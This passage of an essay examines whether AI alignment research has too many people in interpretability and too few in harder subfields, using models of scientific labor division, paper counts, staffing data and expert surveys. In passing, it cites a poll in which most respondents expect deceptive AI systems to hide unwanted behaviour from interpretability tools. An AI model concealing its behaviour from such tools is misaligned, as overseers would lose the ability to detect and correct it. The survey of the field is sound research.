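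Nanda agrees with parts of both cases. When Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 17 and 21 July 2025, mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Nanda said that anyone trying to allocate people efficiently should expect the subfield to be "disproportionately oversubscribed". He wanted more talented people in every part of AI safety, including interpretability, but thought some other parts needed them more.

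Nanda gave several reasons for the imbalance. He calls interpretability a "nerd snipe", a puzzle that technical people find hard to resist. It also has better teaching materials than newer areas such as AI control and model organisms, and beginners need little computing power. Its researchers are good at publicity, while in his opinion most people in AI safety are bad at it. He suggested that AI control could be just as appealing if its researchers presented it as a contest of wits against a possibly superhuman schemer. Researchers in other subfields could gain some of these advantages by writing better tutorials and explaining their work better, so the imbalance might not last. Nanda said it could change quite rapidly.

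He was also concerned that few people seemed excited about making AI systems safe, rather than finding out whether they are. His examples included scalable oversight and ways of detecting subtle misalignment that would still work if developers trained against them. These remarks carry some weight because he leads an interpretability team and has good reason to want more applicants. He expected some listeners to suspect him of promoting his own subfield, and said he advises people who aren't particularly specialised to pursue other opportunities.

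Even so, he thinks many people in AI safety take neglectedness too far, because they assume that a researcher could do equally well in any subfield. He believes he would be much less effective elsewhere, even leaving aside the knowledge he has built up. Short feedback loops motivate him, and he finds the problems beautiful. So he thinks someone who is more or less indifferent between subfields should probably choose a more neglected one, while someone with an unusual talent for interpretability may do more good by staying.

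Nanda's interviewer wondered whether a 19-year-old could be suited to interpretability but not to AI control. Nanda admitted that he had no experimental data and answered from his experience as a mentor. He thinks the best junior researchers are much better than the decent ones, but he is less sure how well exceptional ability transfers between areas. In his view, some people are so driven and flexible that they would probably succeed in most areas. Others are outstanding experimental scientists, which helps in both interpretability and AI control but matters less in much of machine learning. A third group could make themselves do ordinary machine learning but would be much less motivated.

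Personal fit would have to be very strong to outweigh a large difference in neglectedness. In the made-up comparison between problems with 100 people and ten, a newcomer would have to be about ten times as productive on the crowded problem to do equal good there. Few beginners could know whether they would be. Nanda recommends that people try more than one subfield, because they can easily learn only about interpretability, decide it is amazing and never consider anything else. He also wants them to apply widely, since he thinks people are very bad at judging where they fit. He would be sad to see someone who could do solid work in interpretability apply only to AI control, narrowly miss out and not get in anywhere.

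Nanda also points out that a subfield can grow only as fast as it can hire and mentor people. This complicates the case against easy entry, because a surplus of applicants to interpretability may add more rejections than researchers. The harm would then fall mainly on rejected applicants who might have found a place elsewhere, and on subfields with too few good applicants to fill their places.

### Where the facts are in dispute

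Some of the disagreement is about time. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Benson-Tilsen partly agreed that working on whatever is easy suits a young science, and expected that the alignment field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems this way, but objected that it would take far too long because the arrival of advanced AI sets a deadline. But a deadline can also count against working on the hard problems. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped to organise ILIAD, considers theoretical alignment research neglected, tractable and important, yet accepts that it may come too late and that experimental work on existing models may succeed where theory doesn't. Two people who expect advanced AI in the same year could therefore disagree about what newcomers should do.

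People might disagree about what the hard problems lose when easy ones attract recruits. If most newcomers lack the background for the hard problems, as Wentworth believes, redirecting them would gain very little. The loss would come from suitable people the field never reached, or from money and attention that went elsewhere. One commenter who values experimental work worried that its growing dominance might make it harder for theoretical research to attract talent and resources. That depends on whether the subfields share funders and mentors, and whether those funders would otherwise have paid for theory.

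The value of easy problems as training depends on what people work on next and how much of their skill transfers. Career histories can show how many interpretability researchers later move to AI control or scalable oversight. They are less useful for testing Nanda's claim about personal fit, because nobody can observe the same person spending five years in each subfield.

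## When an uneven division of researchers is a mistake

Even complete career data couldn't show by itself whether alignment has too many people in one subfield. If 80 percent of its researchers worked on interpretability, that could be far too many, about right or too few, depending on how much one more researcher would add there and how much the same person would add elsewhere. If the person would add more elsewhere, moving them increases the field's total progress. Each move usually makes that difference smaller, because returns tend to diminish as a subfield grows. The best division is the one at which an additional researcher would add the same amount in any subfield, and it may leave the subfields with very different numbers of people.

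Take an invented field of 100 researchers, with *x* people on a tractable problem and *y* on a hard one. Total progress is

√*x* + 2√*y*

The square roots represent diminishing returns. The 2 combines importance and difficulty, so the same number of people produce twice as much value on the hard problem, even if they get less done. One more researcher adds about 1/(2√*x*) on the tractable problem and 1/√*y* on the hard one. These are equal when *y* = 4*x*, so the best division is 20 people on the tractable problem and 80 on the hard one, which gives total progress of 22.4, compared with 21.2 for an even split.

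If the 2 multiplied √*x* instead, the best division would put 80 people on the tractable problem. Someone who knew only the headcounts couldn't tell whether putting 80 people on the tractable problem was the best division or the reverse of it.

### When credit spreads scientists out

Scientists mostly choose their own problems, and they choose partly for credit. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) asks whether this could still lead to a good division of labor. Kitcher, a philosopher, imagined chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Each method has a "return function", the chance that it succeeds if *n* people use it. Everyone agrees that crystallography is the better bet, so chemists who ignore credit and simply pick the better method all use it. If it fails, nobody has tried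 the alternative.

Some invented numbers show how much this can lower the chance of success. Suppose that with unlimited staff crystallography would succeed with probability 0.5 and model-building with probability 0.3, and that at most one of them can work. With *n* people, a method's probability of success is a fraction 1 − e^(−0.1*n*) of what it would be with unlimited staff, which is one of the two forms Kitcher considers. If all 100 chemists use crystallography, they have a 50 percent chance of finding the structure. The best division, with 53 on crystallography and 47 on model-building, raises the chance to 79.5 percent.

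Kitcher then replaces these chemists with egoists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win, so each person's chance is the method's chance divided by the number of people using it. When all 100 work on crystallography, each has a 0.5 percent chance of winning, while the first to switch to model-building would have almost 3 percent. People keep switching until 63 are on crystallography and 37 on model-building, which gives the community a 79.2 percent chance of success. The egoists therefore do almost as well as a perfect planner and much better than the high-minded chemists.

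Kitcher also thinks a very small minority of researchers can be valuable. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology than everyone abandoning the theory, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable on the evidence of the time.

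In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens applied similar reasoning to the priority rule, by which the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and those close behind get little or none. He explains the rule as a way of dividing resources among research programmes. When a second success would add little to the first, society gains little from people who join a programme that will probably succeed without them. Giving little or no credit for coming second discourages them from joining.

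Credit works this well only under certain conditions. In Kitcher's second form of return function, a method achieves little until a critical mass of people work on it. Suppose each method needs 30 people to reach its full chance of success, and everyone works on crystallography. A chemist who left alone would have about a 0.1 percent chance of the prize, while one who stayed would have 0.5 percent, so nobody leaves. If six people left together, each would have slightly more than 0.5 percent. Kitcher therefore thinks that laboratory heads who take their students with them can make a community more flexible. In alignment, a mentor who opens a stream in a neglected subfield might do the same for newcomers who would never go there alone.

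Kitcher's egoists also need to know the return functions. Kitcher defends this assumption as an idealisation of scientists' rough sense that a method has too many people or too few. Alignment researchers don't seem to share even that rough sense, since Wentworth and Gao couldn't agree on whether four well-known lines of research had any value for aligning superhuman systems.

Strevens's later paper, *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), examines how the priority rule can fail and leave far too many researchers in one programme. One possible cause is a bias that draws scientists towards a particular kind of programme. A braking effect may dampen the rush, but more people still join than the programme's merits justify. Romero's *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017) objects that the case for the priority rule assumes a lot about whether findings can be replicated. If the first result is wrong,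 a second attempt is very valuable, but the rule discourages it. The three papers on group composition in tiny neural networks, where later authors found gaps in earlier explanations, suggest that second attempts matter in interpretability too.

The theory also fits some kinds of research better than others. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, argue that it suits races with one definite goal, such as finding the structure of DNA, but that scientists more often work on related questions and build on each other's results. They simulated this more common kind of research as a landscape in which each location is an approach and its height is the significance of what the approach would reveal. Simulated scientists who favoured approaches that others had already explored ("followers") did worse than scientists who ignored each other. Those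 who avoided already explored approaches did far better than both, and they also made followers more productive in mixed groups. So the number of people in a subfield may matter less than how many of them are repeating each other's approaches.

### Why people may crowd in anyway

Kitcher's egoists came close to the best division but didn't reach it, because they moved until each person's average reward was equal across methods, while the best division equalises marginal returns. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models this difference economically. A person who joins a crowded race gets an equal share of the expected reward, but much of that share would otherwise have gone to the people already in the race, so it adds nothing to the total.

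A small example adapted from theirs has two researchers and two problems, worth 2 and 1. One researcher working alone solves either problem with probability 3/8, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. If both choose the more valuable problem, each expects 0.5 and would expect 0.375 by moving to the other. So both stay, and their expected total is 1, when it would have been 1.125 if one had moved.

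If doubling the number of researchers always raises a problem's chance of solution by the same percentage, average and marginal returns stay in a fixed proportion, so equalising one equalises the other. This can't hold indefinitely, because a probability can't exceed one. Additional people must eventually matter less and less on the most crowded problems, and in the standard models of patent races this leads too many people to work on the problems with the highest returns, which Hopenhayn and Squintani call "hot". If all problems are equally valuable but some are easier to solve, the easy ones are hot, and too many people work on them.

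The best division would achieve up to about 20 percent more than competition does, given one plausible range of values for innovations. The losses can be much larger when researchers move to a new problem each time someone solves the old one and each move uses up resources. In a rough calculation of this case based on estimates of patent values, competition achieved only 28 percent of what was possible, but the whole loss came from the resources used up by moving too often. Alignment researchers rarely have to leave a subfield because someone else has finished it, so the 20 percent figure is probably more relevant, if either is.

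Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that the number of researchers is fixed, that people on the same problem share its reward equally, and that innovators receive the full social value of what they discover. Under these assumptions, too many people work on problems that really are good. Wentworth's complaint is different, because he thinks much of the popular work has little value. Bryan and Lemus's model in *The direction of innovation* (2017) is somewhat closer to his complaint, because firms race to discover easy but less valuable things. But firms in the model also work on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value for themselves, so competition doesn't always favour the easy option.

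Crowding can also occur among scientists who care only about the value of their own research. *Maximizing the value of science* (Mandler, 2011) models the first project in a new field as a gamble. In one illustration, it is worth 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each later project is worth one more or one less than the previous project. A scientist can expect a value of 0 from starting a new field and 1 from continuing a field whose latest project was worth 1, so everyone continues the existing field while it is going well. Yet a new field has an advantage for science as a whole, because people can drop it if it fails, and it may open several lines of work at once if it succeeds. Most of this benefit goes to people other than the founder, who takes the risk.

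Particle physics partly inspired Mandler's model. By the late 1960s, many physicists had rejected quantum field theory and adopted the fashionable "bootstrap model". A fairly isolated group in the Soviet Union kept working on gauge fields, which later became part of the standard model. Mandler concludes that scientists who know less about each other's work may sometimes produce more value as a group. But the model assumes that scientists agree on the expected value of every project, which makes herding more likely than it would be in a field as divided as alignment.

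Mandler finds that rewarding people for citations can help, since the founder of a field collects citations from everyone who follows, but that it can also fail to bring people into new fields, or bring in too many. Olszewski (2017), in *A theory of citations*, gives a more direct reason for citations to cause crowding. In this model, each researcher could write a paper of some quality on either of two topics. Some researchers write whichever of their two papers would be better. The others write the one they expect to get more citations, and they expect a paper's citations to be proportional to its quality multiplied by the share of later researchers on the same topic.

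In one of Olszewski's examples, two thirds of researchers are better at the first topic and half of all researchers want citations. The first topic begins with twice as many people, so a citation-seeker chooses it unless they could write a paper more than twice as good on the second. This makes the first topic more popular, which raises that threshold to about 2.6 times, then 2.9, and finally three. Half of the citation-seekers who are better at the second topic then work on the first instead, so the first topic has 75 percent of researchers, compared with the two thirds who should work on it.

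Olszewski assumes that evaluators can't compare researchers only with others working on the same topic. If they could, working on a popular topic would bring no advantage. In the model, the popularity of topics affects neither the number of researchers nor the value of a paper, so the loss comes entirely from people writing worse papers than they could have. In the abstract of the published version, Olszewski (2020) argues that the loss is probably greater in disciplines where people are about equally good at every topic. If so, popularity most easily attracts the unspecialised newcomers whom Nanda would rather send to neglected subfields.

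These models predict different effects of crowding because they assume different rewards. Kitcher's egoists compete for a prize, so each additional person lowers everyone's chance of winning, and people eventually move elsewhere. Olszewski's scientists seek citations, so they are drawn to crowded topics, where they have more potential readers. Newcomers to alignment face both incentives, since a popular subfield has more people who might cite their first paper and more employers who can judge it, but also more competitors for each place in a fellowship stream. This competition can correct the imbalance only if applicants notice it early enough to choose something else. Bibliometric studies can test how strongly scientists follow popular topics in practice.

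### Credit that favours the tractable problem

In the invented field of 100 researchers, the square roots satisfy Hopenhayn and Squintani's special condition. If the researchers shared credit equally and the credit on each problem matched the value of the progress on it, they would settle at the best division of 20 and 80 by themselves. The division can go wrong when credit doesn't match value.

Suppose employers and funders give twice as much credit for progress on the tractable problem as for progress on the hard one, because they find it easier to recognise. The total credit is 2√*x* on the tractable problem and √*y* on the hard one. Each person gets 2/√*x* or 1/√*y* in credit, and people move until these are equal, with 80 on the tractable problem and 20 on the hard one. Total progress is 17.9, a fifth less than the 22.4 from the best division. Moving one person to the hard problem would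 add about four times as much progress as it would remove.

A smaller error does much less damage. If credit did not reflect the difference in value, people would split evenly and the field would lose about 5 percent. Near the best division, the marginal returns are almost equal, so misplacing a few people does little harm. A critic therefore has to show that the bias in credit toward visible results is large compared with the real difference in value between the problems, not just that it exists.

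### People who would not otherwise have come

So far we have assumed that the field always has 100 researchers. Kitcher acknowledges making the same assumption and calls it "surely unreasonable". It is especially unreasonable in a dispute about recruitment, because Nanda believes that many interpretability researchers would not otherwise be working on safety.

Suppose that none of the 80 people on the tractable problem would have joined the field without it. The field would then have consisted of the 20 people on the hard problem, and total progress would have been 8.9. Recruiting the 80 doubled it to 17.9. The hard problem's share of researchers fell from 100 percent to 20 percent, but the number working on it stayed at 20.

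| Invented case | On the tractable problem | On the hard problem | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins through the tractable problem | 0 | 20 | 8.9 |
| 80 people join and stay there | 80 | 20 | 17.9 |
| Ten of the 80 later move to the hard problem | 70 | 30 | 19.3 |
| Ten people also leave the hard problem for the tractable one | 90 | 10 | 15.8 |
| Best division of 100 people | 20 | 80 | 22.4 |

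The second row is a distortion only if a better division is feasible. If the 80 could not or would not work on the hard problem, the 22.4 in the last row is not feasible, and the lopsided field is the best available. If ten of them could move to the hard problem after some training, 19.3 is feasible, and keeping them on the tractable problem is a loss even though recruiting them was a gain.

Losing ten people from the hard problem hurts more than gaining ten would help, because so few people work on it. Even so, the field achieves 15.8, well above the 8.9 it would have achieved without the 80 newcomers. People could leave the hard problem because the tractable one looks more exciting, or because funders have spent their money on the newcomers.

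Some of the 80 might also have joined the field anyway and worked on the hard problem. If 60 of them would have done so, 80 people would have worked on the hard problem and none on the tractable one, and progress would again have been 17.9. So in this example, recruiting through the tractable problem does harm only if more than three quarters of the people it attracts would otherwise have worked on the hard problem.

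Wentworth and Soares would presumably object to the 2, since they think the hard problems matter far more than that. Replace it with a weight *w*, and suppose again that 80 newcomers join but ten people leave the hard problem. Recruitment then does more harm than good if

√90 + *w*√10 < *w*√20

which holds when *w* is greater than about 7.2. The threshold is lower if more people leave.

| People who leave the hard problem | Weight above which recruitment does net harm | Best number on the tractable problem at that weight, out of 100 |
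|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.4 | Fewer than 1 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 2 |
| 15 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 17 |

The last column helps show how strong these weights are. Anyone who thinks recruitment did harm by drawing ten of the 20 people away from the hard problem must also think that an ideal field of 100 would have at most two people on the tractable problem. Soares, who expects little from most of the popular work, might well accept this. If Wei Dai is right, progress on the tractable problem could even have negative value, and the newcomers would then do harm even if they drew nobody away from the hard problem.

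Comparing the whole intake with no intake also overstates the case for recruitment, because the first 20 of the 80 people account for half of the progress on the tractable problem. A programme that wants to expand should consider what the next group would add. Suppose there are 80 people on the tractable problem and 20 on the hard one, with the weight back at 2, and the programme brings ten more newcomers to the tractable problem. If this draws three people away from the hard problem, total progress stays almost the same, and if it draws away four, progress falls. So the subfield's growth to its present size could have been good for the field, and further growth could still be a mistake.

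All these results depend on the square roots, which imply that doubling the number of people on a problem raises progress by about 41 percent, whether it starts with two people or two hundred, and that the first few people are extremely productive. The second assumption favors putting people on the tractable problem over leaving it empty. It may also understate what the hard problem loses. With the square root, going from 20 people to ten reduces progress on the hard problem by 29 percent. With Kitcher's critical-mass curve, set to reach full effect at 30 people, the same loss of staff reduces progress by 65 percent. Agent foundations could plausibly be closer to Kitcher's curve, because people there need weeks of discussion with colleagues before they can contribute.

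The formula also treats all researchers as equally able and adds the two kinds of progress. If work on the tractable problem eventually makes the hard one easier, as some people hope interpretability will, the 80 newcomers contribute more than the formula implies. If alignment requires solving both problems, progress on one can't make up for failure on the other, and the outcome may depend on the 20 people working on the hard problem, however many others join the field.

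## What alignment researchers work on

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so estimates of how the field divides its effort rely on conference papers, staff pages, forum posts and fellowship applications. Each of these sources misses some kinds of work, and the gaps affect some subfields much more than others.

### Papers at three conferences

The largest count, a tracker released in 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. It excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. It put 2,328 in the AI safety class and assigned each of those to one of 17 subfields.

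Interpretability had the most papers, with 657, or 28 percent of the total. Alignment training had 457 and scalable oversight had 164. Agent foundations had 27, about one for every 24 in interpretability. These counts mostly describe recent work, since nine tenths of the safety papers date from 2024 or later.

The count leaves out preprints, workshop papers and forum posts, where much safety research appears. It includes only nine papers on AI control in eight years, while Arb Research's review lists 22 pieces of work on control for the year to November 2025. Giving each paper a single subfield also hides overlaps, because a paper that uses interpretability to detect deception can count towards interpretability or deception, but not both.

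The tracker's makers wanted to score each paper for its relevance to catastrophic risk, but found that language models do this badly. The tracker therefore counts an interpretability paper by someone with little interest in alignment the same as one from a dedicated safety team.

### Authors outside the safety organisations

To find out who backed the papers, the tracker's makers searched the full texts for names on a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. They then used a language model to classify each name as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a backer on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve had one (16 percent). The real share is probably a little higher, since they estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations.

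Fellowships and safety grants can account for only part of interpretability's lead. If the subfield kept its 28 percent share in 2026, it had about 270 of the 954 papers. Even if all 150 papers with a visible link to a safety organisation or funder were on interpretability, about 120 interpretability papers had no such link. MATS led more papers than any other organisation on the list, but its 48 papers were only about 2 percent of the total over the whole period.

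This weakens one argument against easy entry points. In Wentworth's story, Bob stays on an easy problem because his funders keep paying him, but most people who write safety papers don't seem to depend on safety funders. Still, a doctoral student needs publications as much as a grant holder does. A student who learned interpretability from free tutorials and wrote a paper on a university stipend would also count as an outsider here. So the figures limit how much effect recruitment programmes can have had, but they don't show how many people chose interpretability because it was easy to enter.

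### Whether interpretability gained or lost ground

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, made a similar count but drew the boundaries differently. They covered 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model picked out candidates from titles and abstracts, and a second pass dropped those in which safety was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers.

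| Subfield | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
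| Agent foundations | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
| AI control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Both counts put interpretability first and agent foundations near the bottom. They also show nearly the same growth in safety research as a whole, which reached just over 6 percent of accepted papers in 2025. But they show opposite histories for interpretability. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability, counted together with a few monitoring papers, fell from 55.9 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025, while agent foundations fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent. In the tracker's data, adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

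Different definitions probably explain much of the conflict. An image classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon after someone changes a few pixels has a robustness problem, and many robustness papers of those years were about image classifiers. Silva and Oduro excluded such work as reliability research. They included interpretability research on toy models if it gave some general insight into how models represent things or reason. Both rules raise interpretability's share, especially in the early years. The tracker's makers seem to have accepted more robustness work, since they found more than twice as many papers on it at fewer conferences, although their count also ends a year later.

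The early samples are also small. Silva and Oduro found 34 safety papers in 2020, so 55.9 percent is 19 papers. Reclassifying five of them would move the share by about 15 percentage points. Silva and Oduro mark the shares as unstable for any year with fewer than 50 papers.

Paper counts are more informative than shares. Agent foundations had six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, so it didn't shrink, even though its share fell almost to zero. Over the same years, interpretability and monitoring grew from 19 papers to more than 400. In the invented field of 100 researchers, this resembles 80 newcomers joining the tractable problem while the same 20 people stay on the hard one, rather than a mass departure from the hard problem. But the agent foundations counts are very small, and people in that subfield often write for forums instead of conferences, so some could have left without affecting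 the counts.

Interpretability's share of safety research depends at least as much on how "safety" is defined as on how papers are sorted within it, so an exact figure means little without the definition. Silva and Oduro compared their results with an earlier classification by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who used a broader definition that included uncertainty, verification and all work on explaining models. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva and Oduro classified only 27 percent as safety in their first pass. They put most of the others in reliability or general machine learning.

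The sorting seems fairly reliable. A second language model classified a sample of the papers and chose the same broad group of subfields for 85 percent of them. Errors on that scale could change whether red-teaming or alignment training ranks higher, but they could hardly explain a gap of 761 papers to 37.

### A different view of what is missing

Silva and Oduro argue that safety research neglects the harm AI already does to people, above all to Black people. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who held that Western thought takes one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, to stand for all of humanity. In their view, AI safety repeats this when it treats extinction as a catastrophe and racism as mere bias. They do not try to settle whether alignment has too many interpretability researchers.

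They also found that about 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 69 percent of AI ethics papers. About 1 percent of safety papers involve studies of people, and even fewer use evidence from deployed systems. Only 11 percent of safety abstracts and 2 percent of interpretability abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities.

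Safety's low score follows partly from the definitions, because Silva and Oduro classify research on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a frontier safety problem. They acknowledge this and add checks that don't depend on the label. For example, only three of 254 papers focused on race describe the harm in the vocabulary of safety. This is good evidence that the safety and ethics communities work separately, but weaker evidence of neglect, because ethics researchers published almost as many papers in 2025 as safety researchers did and may be the right people to study racial harm.

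The reliance on automated metrics does not prove neglect either, since an automated test of whether a model refuses to help with a weapon may still protect people. But the figure fits the idea that quick feedback attracts researchers. A computer can score an experiment in minutes, while a study of how a system treats patients or job applicants may take months and need permission from whoever runs the system.

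*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical and financial uses, persuasion or misinformation. Strauss and colleagues attribute this pattern in large part to access. They found the high-stakes papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they may have missed some.

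They think commercial incentives discourage companies from studying the harm their own products do, and that outsiders lack the data to study it. A newcomer can download GPT-2 and study its internals for free, but can't get a company's records of how people use its chatbot. Research on deployed systems may therefore be short of people because it is hard to enter, even if it would be quite tractable for anyone with the data.

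Silva and Oduro also criticise the field by its own standards. Of the 2,182 papers, 28 are about control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk, the topics closest to the catastrophes that safety researchers warn about. Soares similarly complained that most alignment research has little to do with the hard part of the problem, though he presumably would not want more researchers to audit deployed systems.

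### Staff and a year of published work

Counts of staff can include people who don't write conference papers. A September 2025 list of technical safety organisations includes about 620 full-time-equivalent staff, counting both researchers and others. The organisations listed under interpretability employ 122 of these staff, or about a fifth. The list's compiler estimated staff numbers largely from the organisations' websites.

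However, the list gives each organisation a single category. It puts all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff under interpretability, although many of them work on other kinds of alignment. Without Anthropic's staff, the subfield's share would be 13 percent. The list also puts Google DeepMind's 30 people under miscellaneous research, which understates interpretability's share because they presumably include Nanda's interpretability team.

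The list has eight people in agent foundations, at three small organisations. It used to include ten more at MIRI, but MIRI ended that work in 2024 and is now on a companion list of non-technical organisations, categorised as advocacy. One organisation's change of direction removed more than half of the subfield's listed staff, and it would be hard to attribute that drop to where newcomers choose to start.

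Evaluations seem to account for a much larger share of people than of conference papers. The UK's AI Security Institute and two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, have about 100 people between them, or 16 percent of the total, while dangerous-capability evaluations were 2 percent of the tracker's safety papers. Some of those 100 people do other work, but conference papers are still a poor measure of how many people work on evaluations.

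Several readers objected that the list leaves out safety researchers at universities and companies that don't describe themselves as safety organisations. The size of this omission depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on adjusting models' behaviour after their initial training. Adding them would almost double the list and cut interpretability's share to roughly a tenth.

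Arb Research's review for 2025 comes closest to covering work published outside conferences. According to its *Methodology*, the compilers gathered over 3,000 links from preprints that mentioned AI safety or alignment, papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts on the field's two main forums. They filtered the links with a language model, then went through the remaining ones by hand and sorted them into about 70 research agendas. They left out policy and most work on misuse.

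The review has about 770 entries, with some work appearing more than once. Interpretability accounts for around 200, or 26 percent, which is close to its share of conference papers even though the two counts used very different methods. Evaluations, including red-teaming, account for 24 percent. Theory accounts for 8 percent, and agent foundations in the narrow sense is only a small part of that. Counting forum posts therefore makes theoretical work more visible, but it is still far behind interpretability and evaluations. The review's slant towards legible work may exaggerate the gap.

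### What applicants choose

An imbalance in published work could begin with the applicants or with the people who select them. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* offers some evidence from MATS's summer 2026 cohort. The analysis is unsigned but almost certainly MATS's own work, since it uses the programme's application records and aims to inform the design of the next cohort.

Of 2,203 applicants, who could choose several tracks, 1,683 (76 percent) chose empirical work and 687 (31 percent) chose theory. Among the 126 people who received offers, 85 percent had chosen empirical work and 29 percent theory. Selection made the imbalance somewhat larger, but most of it already existed among applicants. Applicants may have considered which mentors were available, so their choices may not reflect what they would most like to do.

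Nearly a third of applicants were willing to consider theory, a much larger share than theory has of published work. A lack of interested people may not be the reason theoretical subfields are small. But choosing an extra track takes little effort, and someone who chose both tracks and then joined an empirical stream is counted under both. The empirical track also combines interpretability with oversight, control and evaluations, so these figures don't measure how many applicants wanted interpretability in particular.

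### What experts would prioritise

Shares alone can't show distortion, so it helps to compare them with experts' views of where more work would be most useful. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety research, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose areas they knew and rated them from 1 to 5.

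Respondents rated importance by how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated tractability by how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. The tractability question also partly measures neglectedness, because $10 million is a much larger proportional increase for a small subfield than for a big one. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings, which should therefore rank areas roughly by marginal return, although a five-point scale can't show how large the differences are.

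Enough people rated 76 of the areas to rank them.

| Area | Rank out of 76 | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 2 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Control of untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
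| Model organisms of misalignment | 22 | 4.07 | 3.86 | 14 |
| Debate between AI systems | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 |
| Embedded agency (agents that are part of the world they reason about) | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |

The experts rated different parts of interpretability differently. They ranked its application 13th. They put feature and circuit analysis, which is close to the reverse engineering that made the subfield famous, almost level with two topics from agent foundations, and disagreed about it more than about nearly any other area. So the claim that interpretability has too many people might be true of circuits but not of practical uses.

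The low ranks for decision theory and embedded agency suggest that most of these experts don't share Wentworth's or Soares's priorities. But the questions put such work at a disadvantage, because an advance in agent foundations might take more than two years and be difficult to measure. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions may have worked against long-term approaches. The ratings for eliciting latent knowledge fit the story of Alice fairly well, since the experts considered it more important than debate but less likely to progress.

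These ranks are all imprecise. If one of the seven people who rated the importance of circuit analysis had given it 5 instead of 1, it would have risen from 60th to 49th. Respondents may also have favoured their own areas, but this can't be checked because the survey was anonymous.

There is less evidence for more recent years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, groups its priorities by topic and doesn't rank them, but it stresses three in light of the previous year's developments: growing misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and ways to evaluate and control systems that resist oversight. It also makes society's ability to withstand AI failures a main area of research. Interpretability could help with the third priority but is not one of the three.

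CaML's *what is the alignment community thinking* polled forum users, and 84 percent of those who answered one question agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The poll didn't compare subfields. CaML, which wants AI to show compassion to all sentient beings, also asked a panel of 14 researchers, who were more evenly split. Several of them mainly study animals or digital minds, so they are a poor sample of the alignment field.

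The division between technical safety research and other work, such as advocacy and policy, may matter more than the division among technical subfields. In a February 2026 survey, 58 people due to attend a meeting for those who work on existential risk each named up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 percent named technical safety research, which came tenth of 14 fields, behind advocacy and policy. One critic objected that the organisers had mostly invited people from a single intellectual circle.

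Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, found that about 125 alignment researchers were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, and least excited about theory. The experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) also favoured mechanistic interpretability and evaluations, along with governance research. It is hard to tell from such surveys whether the field has its priorities right or has recruited too many people through interpretability, who may come to believe in it because they work on it.

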